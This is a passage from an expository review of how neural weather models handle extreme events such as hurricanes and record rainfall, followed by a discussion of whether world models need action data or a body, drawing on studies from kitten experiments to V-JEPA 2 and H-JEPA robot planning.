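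A network trained on ERA5 learns the dataset's errors along with its physics. For example, ERA5 underestimates the strongest winds in tropical cyclones (Chalumeau, Renard and colleagues, 2026, *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?*), so a network can match its training data perfectly and still forecast hurricanes that are too weak.

Some researchers have tried to do without reanalysis. Aardvark Weather, which Anna Allen and colleagues published in *Nature* in 2025, starts its forecasts from raw readings and beat the main US global model on many variables with about a tenth of the usual data. But its training still used ERA5, a reanalysis dataset, as the target. ECMWF's experimental GraphDOP, from 2024, learns only to predict future observations from past ones, and makes useful forecasts up to five days ahead. GraphDOP is therefore better evidence that a network can learn how weather moves from measurements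 alone. The models in the rest of this section all learned from reanalysis or similar data.

### The hurricane record

Google DeepMind published its hurricane model, WeatherNext Cyclones, in *Nature* in August 2026. The company trained it on nearly 20 terabytes of global atmospheric data and the observed paths and strengths of nearly 5,000 storms. On storms from 2023 and 2024, its three-day forecasts of path, strength and wind extent were on average as good as earlier models' two-day forecasts, according to Google DeepMind's *AI model achieves breakthrough in forecasting cyclones* (2026).

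The model has also done well in live use. In 2025 it predicted the path and Category 5 strength of Hurricane Melissa a week before the storm hit Jamaica, while other models disagreed on the track (Michigan Public, 2025). In October 2026, conventional models at first forecast that Hurricane Isaias would head towards southeastern Louisiana. DeepMind's model forecast the western Florida Panhandle from the start, and the storm came ashore there, near Destin (Meszaros, 2026, *How AI is transforming hurricane forecasts*).

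Forecast errors over a whole season are better evidence than forecasts of two famous storms. *The AI Model that Continues to Blow Away the Competition* (Lowry, 2026) gives error figures for the Atlantic and the eastern and central Pacific up to 6 September, compiled by James Franklin, a former branch chief at the US National Hurricane Center. DeepMind's errors in storm position were lower than those of the center's official forecasts, by as much as 30 per cent at five days. The two were about equally accurate on storm strength, where a method that combines several models and corrects their biases did better than either.

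The center has used DeepMind's model in its own forecasts since 2025, so the comparison doesn't fully separate the model from the human forecasters. The center's forecasters also deliberately give up some accuracy by changing forecasts gradually, because officials can't reverse an evacuation every six hours, whereas a model's forecast can change sharply from one run to the next. DeepMind's forecasts for Hurricane Lowell in September had much lower position errors than the official ones but at first varied far more between runs.

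Good forecasts of a storm's path are weak evidence that a network could handle unprecedented weather, because large-scale winds steer a hurricane and those winds are not rare even when the storm is. A storm's strength depends more on processes near its core, which forecasters thought a model had to simulate in fine detail. WeatherNext Cyclones works on a 28 km grid, too coarse to show the core properly, and a smaller version on a 111 km grid also does well. Google DeepMind calls the reason for this an open question. The network has probably learned how a storm's strength relates to the surrounding atmosphere and the storm's recent history, which would be useful but would not amount to simulating the core.

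Other AI models have had much more trouble with strength. Lowry reports that ECMWF's AI model, AIFS, was worse at forecasting it last season than a forecast based on typical past storms. In 2026 ECMWF added a second network that learns to correct AIFS's errors, using the storm's predicted path and the temperature, wind and humidity around it. ECMWF's *Improving tropical cyclone intensity forecasts with a simple AI correction* describes the results on 2025 storms as comparable to those of leading systems, and Lowry says the correction cut the error by a factor of three. AIFS's forecasts evidently contained much of the information needed to work out a storm's strength, although the strength they gave was wrong.

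### Checking a forecast against the balance of forces

A forecast can also fail a physical test before the weather arrives. Air accelerates from high towards low pressure, and the Earth's rotation deflects it, to the right in the Northern Hemisphere. Away from the ground and outside the tropics, the two effects nearly cancel, so the wind blows along lines of equal pressure at a speed of

$$V = \frac{1}{\rho f}\,\frac{\Delta p}{\Delta x}$$

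where $\rho$ is the density of the air, $\Delta p/\Delta x$ is the change in pressure with distance, and $f$, the Coriolis parameter, measures the effect of the rotation at that latitude. Suppose the pressure changes by 1 hPa (100 pascals) over 100 km, the density is 1.2 kg/m³ and $f$ is 0.0001 per second. Then

$$V = \frac{100}{1.2 \times 0.0001 \times 100{,}000} \approx 8.3\ \text{m/s}$$

If a forecast shows this pressure pattern over a wide area with a steady wind of 4 m/s, its wind and pressure are inconsistent. Friction slows and turns the air near the ground, so testers use winds higher up.

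In a hurricane the air also moves in a tight circle, which adds a term:

$$\frac{1}{\rho}\frac{\partial p}{\partial r} = \frac{V^2}{r} + fV$$

Here $r$ is the distance from the centre. If the pressure rises by 1 hPa per kilometre at 50 km from the centre, and $f$ is 0.00005, its value at about 20 degrees north, the balanced wind is about 63 m/s. The simpler formula would give nearly 1,700 m/s, so a network can't get hurricanes right with the rule that works for ordinary weather.

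Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues (2025) applied this test in *Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?* They used FourCastNet, an early NVIDIA network, and 20 Category 5 storms from 2018 to 2023. In ERA5 the balance held at every distance from the centre, because the physics-based model behind the record obeys it. In FourCastNet's forecasts it failed within about 200 km of the centre. The forecasts placed the strongest winds closer to the centre than the pressure pattern implied.

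### Disturbing a calm atmosphere

A network might also satisfy such a balance only because nearly every training example does. In *Dynamical Tests of a Deep-Learning Weather Prediction Model*, Hakim and Masanam (2023) broke the balance and checked whether Huawei's Pangu-Weather network would restore it.

They started from the average winter or summer atmosphere, which is smoother than any real day. Left alone, the network would turn this average into something else, so they calculated that one-step change and subtracted it at every step. With $N$ for the network and $\bar x$ for the average state, the rule was

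$$x_{t+1} = N(x_t) - \big[N(\bar x) - \bar x\big]$$

An undisturbed atmosphere then stays as it is, so any change is the network's response to the disturbance. Nothing in the training required a signal to take time to reach distant places, and Hakim and Masanam expected a local disturbance to affect the whole globe at once.

The hardest of the four tests lowered the height of one pressure surface by 100 m over part of the North Pacific and left the wind, the temperature and all other levels unchanged. Such a state hardly occurs in nature. In the model's forecast, air was flowing towards the low at about 5 m/s after an hour. After three hours it was moving at up to 10 m/s and had turned clockwise, and after six it blew nearly along the lines of equal height, close to balance. By then the low had filled from 100 m to 58 m as its energy went into the wind. The swing plane of a free pendulum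 takes about nine hours to make a quarter turn at that latitude, so the timing is about right. On the equator, where the Earth's rotation has no such effect, the wind turned much more slowly.

The other tests also roughly matched theory and observation. Weak steady heating in the tropics sent waves towards the poles over 20 days. A dip in the winter jet stream grew into storms with fronts. In the summer Atlantic, low-pressure areas weaker than about 5 hPa died out, while stronger ones grew into hurricanes, and the stronger they were, the more northerly their tracks. A low that grew rapidly in one run decayed when Hakim and Masanam removed all the water vapour. Pangu-Weather has no explicit term for the heat that condensing vapour releases, so it must have learned that hurricanes depend on moisture.

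These are good tests of whether a prediction changes when the deciding variable does. A network that pasted together similar past days would not be expected to turn the wind at the right rate. However, Hakim and Masanam compared the results with textbook behaviour, not with a physics-based model run on the same disturbances, so the results show that the responses have the right form and roughly the right speed, but not that the amounts are accurate. The results are also consistent with FourCastNet's failure near the eye, because the Pacific disturbance was up to 2,000 km in radius and these networks do worst on small-scale detail.

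In the real atmosphere, a tiny error in the starting conditions grows very fast, first in small features such as thunderstorms, which limits how far ahead anyone can forecast. Tobias Selz and George Craig found in 2023 that tiny errors grew far too slowly in Pangu-Weather, which would wrongly imply that the weather is predictable indefinitely. Starting errors as large as those in present-day forecasts grew about as fast as they did in a physics-based model. The fault therefore hardly affected ordinary forecasts, but it would mislead anyone who used Pangu-Weather to study the limits of forecasting.

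### Training without the strongest storms

A "gray swan" is an event that is physically possible but so rare that it is missing from the record. Nobody can test a forecast of a storm that hasn't happened, so Sun and colleagues simulated the problem by removing strong storms from FourCastNet's training data and then testing its forecasts of Category 5 storms.

The researchers made five training sets from ERA5 and trained five copies of the network on each, 25 in all. Each copy forecast the 20 test storms from 51 slightly different starting states.

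| Training data | Forecasts of Category 5 storms |
|---|---|
| Everything, 1979–2015 | Deepened below 970 hPa, the threshold for Category 5 in ERA5, though somewhat too weak |
| A random quarter removed, major storms kept | About the same |
| Every moment with a tropical low below 988 hPa removed (roughly Categories 3 to 5) | Barely fell below 980 hPa |
| The same, but only for the western Pacific or only for the North Atlantic | Many storms in that ocean fell well below 970 hPa |

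The networks trained without strong storms did worst when a forecast began with the storm already stronger than any in their tropical training data, and they predicted that it would weaken. For Hurricane Lee in 2023, all of their forecasts showed the storm weakening from the start and then slowly regaining strength, with its central pressure staying above 980 hPa for five days. A forecaster who relied on one of them would have expected a moderate hurricane and had no sign that the forecast was wrong. In Kang's experiments, generated balls similarly drifted back towards their training speeds.

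The random removal rules out the smaller amount of data as the cause. The networks trained without strong storms also forecast global weather, hurricane paths and weak hurricanes about as well as the others, so ordinary accuracy scores didn't reveal the problem. Nor is the result explained by the networks violating the wind balance, because those with full training data violated it about as badly.

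The training data without strong hurricanes still contained equally deep lows in the middle latitudes, but these didn't help the network forecast strong hurricanes. Temperature contrasts drive mid-latitude storms, whereas heat from condensing vapour drives hurricanes, and wind and pressure are related differently in the two. The network seems to use what it has learned about hurricanes in one ocean when forecasting them in another. For three of the 13 western Pacific storms, the copies trained without strong Pacific storms did about as well as those trained on all the data.

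FourCastNet is an old model by 2026 standards. Sun and colleagues expect the same result from other models but did not test them. Testing a larger network would be expensive, because it would have to be retrained from scratch several times. The result shows that a network can be accurate on average and still be unable to extrapolate. Until someone repeats the experiment on newer networks, there is reason to doubt that they can extrapolate.

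### Record rain in Dubai

On 16 April 2024, a storm dropped 60 mm of rain on the area around Dubai in 12 hours, according to ERA5. The highest total for that area in the training data was 33 mm. Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting regional gray swans via translocation*, found that Google's GraphCast and ECMWF's AIFS forecast more than 50 mm five days ahead, at the right place and nearly the right time. A third network, FuXi, forecast less than 33 mm five days ahead and 44 mm one day ahead.

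This may not be extrapolation, because heavier rain from the same kind of storm had fallen elsewhere in the Northern Hemisphere during the training period. Sun's team calls learning from such events "translocation". To test for it, they changed the training data so that rain from similar storms outside the Dubai area never exceeded 30 mm in 12 hours, and trained GraphCast a little further on the altered data. Its forecast for Dubai fell to slightly above 30 mm. It still predicted the winds and pressures well, and its global accuracy in 72 test forecasts hardly changed.

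The experiment is strong evidence that GraphCast doesn't treat Dubai as a separate place with its own rainfall limit. It is weaker evidence that the network can't extrapolate, because capping the rain put false examples in the training data. GraphCast was trained on storms that had enough moisture for 60 mm of rain but produced 30, so even a network with a good rule for rain would have unlearned it. The hurricane study avoided this problem by deleting the strong storms instead of altering them.

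GraphCast also has trouble with extremes that are inside its training range. For five storms that each dropped more than 90 mm in 12 hours, its five-day forecasts peaked between 30 and 60 mm, although the training data included a storm with 126 mm. This is partly because GraphCast is trained to minimise squared error. If it forecasts a narrow band of heavy rain 50 km from the right place, it is penalised both where the rain fell and where it was forecast. A smooth, weak band over a wider area gets a lower error. FuXi's training penalised errors over longer forecasts, and its rain was smoother still.

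ECMWF's physics-based model also forecast the Dubai storm quite accurately. Zhongwei Zhang and colleagues compared that model with the neural networks GraphCast, Pangu-Weather and FuXi on record-breaking heat, cold and wind, in a paper published in *Science Advances* in April 2026. The physics-based model had smaller errors on all three kinds of record at nearly every forecast length. The networks tended to forecast record heat as too cool and record cold as too warm, and these errors grew with the margin by which the record was broken. The networks presumably lean towards the weather that was normal in their training data, like the language models that reverted to Earth's gravity.

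### Newer models

All the networks in that comparison give a single forecast, and training them on squared error tends to make them predict a blurred average of the possible outcomes. The leading newer models produce an ensemble, a set of forecasts that shows the range of possible outcomes. Google DeepMind's GenCast does this by removing noise, as video generators do. Its successor FGN, the design behind WeatherNext, is trained on the kind of score that Li and Wang proposed for pairs of generated clips, so blurring its forecasts no longer improves its score.

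Chalumeau and colleagues compared these models and NVIDIA's FourCastNet 3 with ECMWF's physics-based ensemble on 178 tropical cyclones. They turned the storm positions in each ensemble into a probability map and scored the map by its probability at the storm's actual position.

| Season and model | Storms located better than by ECMWF's ensemble (%) | Ensemble forecasts that contained the storm (%) |
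|---|---|---|
| 2021–2023: GenCast | 68 | 74.9 |
| 2021–2023: FourCastNet 3 | 58 | 73.5 |
| 2021–2023: ECMWF's ensemble | | 72.4 |
| 2025: FGN | about 90 | 78.9 |
| 2025: GenCast, with further training on ECMWF's operational data | 78 | 78.0 |
| 2025: ECMWF's ensemble | | 66.2 |

The location scores leave out storms that appeared in too few forecasts, which removed 12 of the 53 storms in 2025. Every test case was a storm that formed, so the scores don't penalise a model for predicting cyclones that never appeared. Within those limits, the newer models have clearly overtaken the physics-based ensemble at predicting where storms go. Their advantage was larger around cyclones than over the whole globe, the opposite of what one would expect if they were good only at ordinary weather. But the comparison has no separate test of rare kinds of path, and an earlier study found that Pangu-Weather beat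 physics-based models on typhoon paths overall but did badly on sudden turns (*AI Models Still Lag Behind Traditional Numerical Models in Predicting Sudden-Turning Typhoons* (2025)).

The general models FGN and GenCast still predicted peak winds that were too weak. Even after further training on ECMWF's operational data, where storms are stronger, their winds and pressures stayed closer to those in ERA5 than to that data. WeatherNext Cyclones has largely overcome this weakness by also training on the observed strength of real storms.

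The models preserved the relation between wind and pressure better. Across forecasts, the rank correlation between a storm's strongest wind and its lowest pressure was −0.83 for FGN and −0.84 for GenCast, compared with −0.88 in ECMWF's data. FGN's result is more interesting because its training scores each variable at each location separately and never rewards a match between wind and pressure. The network learned the relation anyway, much as the Othello network learned the board. But a rank correlation shows only that deeper storms tend to have stronger winds. It would be the same if every wind were 20 per cent too weak for its pressure. The balance-of-forces test that FourCastNet failed is stricter, and running it on FGN's archived forecasts would show whether the winds near the centre also have the right speed.

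## Whether a model must act in the world to understand it

Weather models forecast well even though they learn from records of weather that nobody controlled. Many psychologists and roboticists doubt that such learning is enough in general. They argue that an animal or a machine comes to understand the physical world by acting on it, for example by pushing things, dropping them and walking round them. Having a body, real or simulated, through which to act and sense the results is usually called embodiment.

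### The case for a body

In 1963 the psychologists Richard Held and Alan Hein raised ten pairs of kittens in the dark and put each pair in a lit carousel. One kitten walked while the other rode in a basket that moved in step with it, so the two saw much the same things. Afterwards, the kittens that had walked put out their paws when carried towards a surface, blinked at approaching objects, and avoided the deep side of a drop under glass. The kittens that had ridden failed these tests.

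This experiment is good evidence that a kitten must control its own movement to learn to guide its paws by sight. But both kittens in each pair had bodies, and the experiment did not test whether the kittens that were carried could predict what a falling object would do. Those kittens also caught up within days of moving freely in the light.

In 1990, the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad made a more abstract argument, the symbol grounding problem. Someone who tries to learn Chinese from a Chinese–Chinese dictionary goes from one unknown symbol to another and never reaches a meaning. Harnad proposed that some symbols must connect to things through the senses, and that others can then build on them, so a person who knows "horse" and "stripes" can learn "zebra" from a description. The argument is a problem for a model trained only on text, but less so for one trained on video, which at least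 receives images of horses.

The roboticist Rodney Brooks went further in two essays, *Elephants Don't Play Chess* (1990) and *Intelligence without Representation* (1991). He pointed out that evolution took far longer to produce animals that see and move than to get from there to language and logic, and concluded that seeing and moving are the hard part. His robots had no central map or plan. Simple layers of behaviour, such as avoiding obstacles and wandering, responded directly to their sensors, because "the world is its own best model". Brooks therefore thought an intelligent robot needs a body but has little use for an internal model of the world, which is what the makers of world models are trying to build.

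In a 2005 paper, Linda Smith and Michael Gasser give an example from child development in which a ribbon ties a baby's ankle to a hanging mobile. The baby kicks at random, the mobile moves, and the baby kicks more. The baby produces the data it learns from, and feels each kick as it sees the result. Smith and Gasser argue that such overlapping signals allow each sense to train the others.

People often treat these arguments as support for a single claim, but there are three:

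- **Action data help.** A model learns more from the same video if it also receives a record of the actions.
- **Action data are necessary.** No amount of video can teach some physical facts.
- **A physical body is necessary.** Recorded actions, or actions in a simulator, are not enough, and the learner needs limbs and senses of its own.

### What watching can't reveal

The best argument that action data are necessary concerns mass. Gravity pulls on a ball of mass $m$ with a force $mg$, so without air its acceleration is $mg/m = g$, and the mass cancels out. If two balls look identical but one weighs 1 kg and the other 4 kg, both take 0.64 s to fall 2 m. A million films of falling balls would not show which is which. But if someone pushes each ball with a force of 8 newtons on a smooth floor, the accelerations are 8 and 2 m/s², and

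$$m = F/a$$

gives the masses.

People also choose their actions for reasons, and those reasons can mislead an observer. Suppose half the doors in a building are heavy and half are light, and all look the same. People who know the building use two hands on 90 per cent of the heavy doors and 10 per cent of the light ones.

| | One hand | Two hands |
|---|---|---|
| Time to open a heavy door | 3 s | 2 s |
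| Time to open a light door | 1 s | 0.8 s |
| Average when people choose as usual | 1.2 s | 1.9 s |
| Average when a coin decides | 2 s | 1.4 s |

Every door opens faster with two hands, but in the ordinary footage two-handed openings take longer on average. A model that learned only from this footage would predict that using a second hand makes a door open more slowly. The computer scientist Judea Pearl distinguishes $P(y \mid x)$, the probability of an outcome when one sees $x$ happen, from $P(y \mid do(x))$, its probability when someone makes $x$ happen. A robot that tried both methods at random would measure the second probability.

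Neither example shows that the learner itself has to act. Video of someone else opening doors at random would correct the mistake about hands, and so would ordinary footage in which the heavy doors looked heavy. Video also shows collisions, whose outcomes do depend on mass. If a ball rolling at 3 m/s hits a ball at rest, slows to 1 m/s and sends the second ball off at 4 m/s, the first has lost 2 m/s and the second has gained 4 m/s, so the first has twice the mass. As with the paired objects in Principia, the scale of the picture cancels out of the ratio.

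Collisions give only mass ratios, however. To get kilograms, the learner needs one known force or one known mass. A force sensor in a robot's wrist can provide the known force, but so can a film of somebody pressing the ball against a spring scale. The free-fall example therefore shows that some videos lack the information needed to determine mass, and that touch is a convenient way to get it.

Infants are the usual counterexample to the claim that understanding requires action. Renée Baillargeon later found the same reaction to the swinging screen in some infants of three and a half months, although infants seldom grasp objects reliably before four or five months. But infants move their eyes, heads and mouths from birth, and some of the knowledge may be innate, so this result doesn't show that they learned by watching alone. In 2005 Jessica Sommerville, Amanda Woodward and Amy Needham gave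 three-month-olds sticky mittens that let them pick up toys, and this helped the infants interpret what they saw. Afterwards, unlike others of the same age, they reacted when another person's hand reached for a different toy.

Models can also recover some information about actions from video. The first version of Genie, from 2024, sorted the changes between frames of platform games into eight kinds of action, without any record of the buttons players pressed. Video generators such as Wan have learned a good deal about 3D structure without controlling a camera.

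### Video from children's heads

If infants learn physics largely by looking, a model might learn it from what infants see. In *Learning Intuitive Physics May Require More than Visual Data*, Su, LeGris and colleagues (2025) trained a V-JEPA model on SAYCam, 472 hours of video from head-mounted cameras worn by three children between the ages of 6 and 32 months. They then compared it with three other models on IntPhys 2, the harder of the two tests that pair possible and impossible events.

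| Model | Training video | Accuracy on IntPhys 2 (%) |
|---|---|---|
| V-JEPA | Children's cameras, 472 hours | 50 |
| VideoMAE | Children's cameras, 472 hours | 53 |
| V-JEPA | Online tutorials, 128 hours | 54 |
| V-JEPA 2 | Mostly internet video, about 1.7 million hours | 52 |

Guessing would give a score of 50 per cent, and people score 96 per cent. Su and colleagues suggest that children may learn physics by matching what they see to their own movements, and that records of motion or action might supply what the models lack.

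The experiment gives little support to that suggestion. All four models failed, but none received action data, so the result can't show whether the lack of it was the cause. They could equally have failed because of the training method, the amount of footage (the most-filmed child contributed 194 hours, or about 19 days of being awake), or the use of prediction error as the score, which was a poor measure of impossibility in the experiment with the ball and the platform.

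Later work makes the training method look more important. Aw, Kotar and colleagues (2026), in *Zero-shot World Models Are Developmentally Efficient Learners*, used BabyView, a newer collection of 868 hours of head-camera video from 34 children. Their network, BabyZWM, receives one whole frame and a random tenth of the patches of another frame taken up to 0.45 seconds later, and predicts the rest of the later frame. Those patches are too few to show what the objects look like, so the network has to take their appearance from the earlier frame and use the patches to work out what moved.

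Researchers can then simulate an action with the trained network. They place a patch of an object in a new position, leave the rest of the later frame blank, and check what else moves in the network's prediction. To test the network on physics, the team used 100 pairs of photographs of a hand moving things on a table. The network received the first photograph, the hand's new position and some fixed background. A prediction counted as right if it was closer to the true second photograph than to the first.

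The larger BabyZWM was right 95 per cent of the time when scored by pixel error. V-JEPA 2 with its usual training got 96 per cent, but on a version of the score that compares descriptions instead of pixels. A V-JEPA 2 trained on the same children's video got 37 per cent. A BabyZWM trained on 132 hours of video from a single child did about as well as the one trained on all 34 children.

BabyZWM is in much the same position as the kitten in the basket, since its frames depend on where a child chose to look and walk, and it has no record of those choices. It still learned that a pushed object moves as a whole and pushes what it touches. A model can therefore learn this much physics without action data, and the failure of the V-JEPA 2 trained on the children's video is due more to V-JEPA 2's method than to the video.

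The test is easy, though, because it covers less than half a second and a rough movement in the right direction usually counts as correct. A stricter measure, which compares how far each part moved, gave 98 per cent for objects moving as a whole but only 84 per cent for objects that fall when they lose their support. The test doesn't include hidden objects, which make up much of IntPhys 2, so its results don't contradict those of Su and colleagues.

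Aw and colleagues also tried 12 scenes that bear on mass. When they moved a dumbbell or a brick into something light, the network predicted that the light object would shift. When they moved the light object into the heavy one, the network predicted that the heavy one would stay still. So a network can learn from watching that things that look heavy are hard to move. The team calls the test preliminary because it has no numerical score, and the objects' weight was easy to guess from their appearance. If two balls looked identical, neither the network nor a person could tell from one photograph which was heavier.

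### Planning with a little robot data

Robots provide the best evidence that action data help. Assran, Bardes and colleagues (2025), in *V-JEPA 2*, trained an encoder on more than a million hours of video with no record of actions. They then froze it and trained a second network, with about 300 million weights, on less than 62 hours of video of people steering a robot arm by remote control. Each action was the change in the robot hand's pose and grip over a quarter of a second. The second network learned to predict the encoder's description of the next frame from its description of the current frame and the action.

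To carry out a task, the system receives a picture of the goal and works in a loop:

1. It encodes the goal picture and the present camera picture as $z_g$ and $z_k$.
2. It draws 800 random movements of the hand and predicts the description that each would lead to.
3. It keeps the movements with the lowest score and draws new ones around them, ten times in all. The score is $\|P(a; s_k, z_k) - z_g\|_1$, the distance between the predicted description and the goal's, where $a$ is the movement and $s_k$ the hand's present state.
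4. The robot makes the chosen movement, the camera takes a new picture, and the loop starts again.

The team tested this on robot arms in two laboratories that were not in the training data, running ten trials of each task in each laboratory. The comparison model, Octo, learned to copy human demonstrations, and the team trained it further on the full set of robot recordings that the 62 hours came from.

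| Task | V-JEPA 2 with robot data (%) | Octo (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Move the hand to a place | 100 | 100 |
| Grasp a cup | 65 | 15 |
| Grasp a box | 25 | 0 |
| Carry a cup | 75 | 15 |
| Carry a box | 75 | 70 |
| Pick up a cup and place it | 80 | 15 |
| Pick up a box and place it | 65 | 10 |

A version of NVIDIA's Cosmos with the same kind of training never completed a pick-and-place task when tested in one of the laboratories. It also took four minutes to choose each movement, compared with 16 seconds for V-JEPA 2.

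These are good results for 62 hours of data, but for the pick-and-place tasks the system received three pictures in order, showing the object in the robot's grip, near its destination, and in place. That may be why it placed the box more often than it managed a simple grasp. Assran and colleagues also tried several camera positions before they found one that worked. The position matters because the network has to infer from the picture which way a command will move the robot, and the robot's base is often out of view.

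The original V-JEPA 2 can't be used to plan because it has no way to represent a command such as "move left". Control therefore requires some link between commands and pictures, but that link may not add much knowledge of physics. The same encoder did poorly on IntPhys 2 and the solid platform test, and a robot can move a cup by predicting accurately where its hand will go while representing little about what holds the cup up. Training on robots doesn't seem to fix this by itself. In FlipTest, the two video predictors built for robots solved fewer pairs than the best general-purpose generators.

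More robot data appear to help further. *RoboJEPA* (2026) trained predictors of this type on recordings from many kinds of robot and fitted a formula for how prediction error changes with network size and the amount of data. The trend carried over to planning. This supports the claim that action data help, but does not show whether they teach anything about objects that video could not.

### What H-JEPA adds

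*H-JEPA* (Zhang, Terver and colleagues, 2026) reports that AMI Labs' model of the same name raised success in a simulated maze to 73 per cent, from 18 per cent with LeWorldModel. Both models learn from frames and actions, and LeWorldModel serves as H-JEPA's lowest level. They differ in how they plan, so the gain is not evidence for learning through action.

In the maze, a four-legged robot called an ant has to walk to a goal. LeWorldModel predicts and plans at a single level. H-JEPA adds levels above it, each predicting twice as far ahead as the one below. The top level plans a rough route, and each level's predicted states become targets for the level below, down to the level that moves the legs. The higher levels retain the ant's position but not the pose of its legs, which changes too fast to predict far ahead.

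The success rate was 18 per cent with one level, 39 with two, 73 with three and 63 with four. A three-level version with one shared description did only about half as well as H-JEPA, so both the longer steps and the separate descriptions mattered. The gain is evidence about planning but has little bearing on embodiment, since every version received action data and none had a physical body.

A different experiment in the same paper does bear on it. The team trained on the real robot recordings that V-JEPA 2 had used, in which the room, lighting and objects change from one recording to the next. There were no live robots in this test. Instead the team measured how closely a planned path $p$ of the robot's hand followed the path $\tilde p$ that a person had steered:

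$$\text{fidelity} = \frac{d(\mathbf 0,\tilde p) - d(p,\tilde p)}{d(\mathbf 0,\tilde p)}$$

Here $d$ is a distance between whole paths and $\mathbf 0$ is the path of a hand that stays still. If the person moved the hand up to 30 cm from its starting point and the planned path strayed 12 cm from the person's path, the fidelity is 60 per cent.

LeWorldModel scored about zero, even though it received the actions. Each recording has its own background, which barely changes, so the easiest way to predict the next description was to encode the room and leave out the arm. Zhang and colleagues then added a training objective that makes the network work out the action from two consecutive descriptions, which requires it to keep track of the arm. Planning then began to work, and adding a second level improved it further.

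The same frames and actions gave very different results depending on whether the training required the description to reflect the actions. For this training method, a requirement like this seems nearly necessary when backgrounds vary. It isn't necessary in general, because V-JEPA 2's encoder learned without actions and its description still showed the arm clearly enough for planning.

### Unfamiliar objects and rooms

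The most relevant tests of whether a model needs a body would put robots in rooms they haven't been in, with objects they haven't handled. Companies claimed this ability for new robot models in late 2026, but their announcements offer little that can be checked. According to Science and Technology Daily, NVIDIA released its robot model GR00T 2 on 9 November, and the Beijing company Shengshu Technology released Motubrain 2.0 on 25 November. A robot running Motubrain 2.0 can reportedly watch a video of a person doing a task and then try the steps itself without more training. The newspaper doesn't say whether the robot succeeds, and it gives no success rates for either model.

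Zhu Jun, who founded Shengshu, describes the training data as a pyramid. A model learns from the internet video at the base that objects don't vanish and cups don't float upwards, and from the much smaller amount of robot data at the top whether a particular grip will slip or a particular force will break something. V-JEPA 2's training also used much more video than robot data. The division is plausible because slipping and breaking depend on friction and strength, which a camera seldom shows, but Zhu is explaining the design of his own company's product, not reporting a test of it.

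Felix and Yanase (2026), in *Robot Generalization Beyond Volume*, call handling tasks, objects and places outside the training data "one of the least solved problems in physical AI". They blame a lack of variety, since a few teams keep recording the same kinds of scene, and they argue that a thousand people with cheap robots would cover far more. Their company is building such a robot, so they have an interest in this conclusion. They propose an experiment to test it but don't report running one. If they are right, whether a robot fails in an unfamiliar kitchen depends more on how many kitchens its makers recorded than on whether it has a body.

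### An experiment that would separate the claims

Held and Hein's design carries over to models almost unchanged. Researchers would train three copies of one network on exactly the same frames:

| Copy | Receives the frames | Receives the record of actions | Chooses the actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Watcher | Yes | No | No |
| Passenger | Yes | Yes | No |
| Driver | Yes | Yes | Yes |

All three would then take the same tests, including some on facts that are hard to see, such as the weights of identical-looking blocks. If the passenger beat the watcher, that would show that action data helps. If the watcher caught up when all three had more frames, action data would speed up learning but not be necessary. If the driver beat the passenger, that would show that choosing actions matters, as well as knowing what someone else chose. To test whether a model needs a physical body, researchers would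 train one driver on a real robot and another in a simulator, then compare them on the real robot.

Georg Ostrovski, Pablo Samuel Castro and Will Dabney ran part of this experiment in 2021, in *The Difficulty of Passive Learning in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, and cited the kittens as an inspiration. One network learned to play Atari games. A second network, identical except for its random starting weights, learned from the same stream of frames, actions and scores but never controlled the game. On most games, the second network played far worse than the first.

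The main reason was that the passenger misjudged moves the driver rarely made and could not correct those errors by trying the moves itself. Being able to act is a real advantage here, and it would also help a robot that overestimates a weak grip. But the score in these games measures how well a network plays, and a network could predict the next frame accurately and still choose badly. The experiment also had no watcher and no physical robot, so it bears on the value of choosing one's own actions but doesn't test whether action data or a physical body is necessary.
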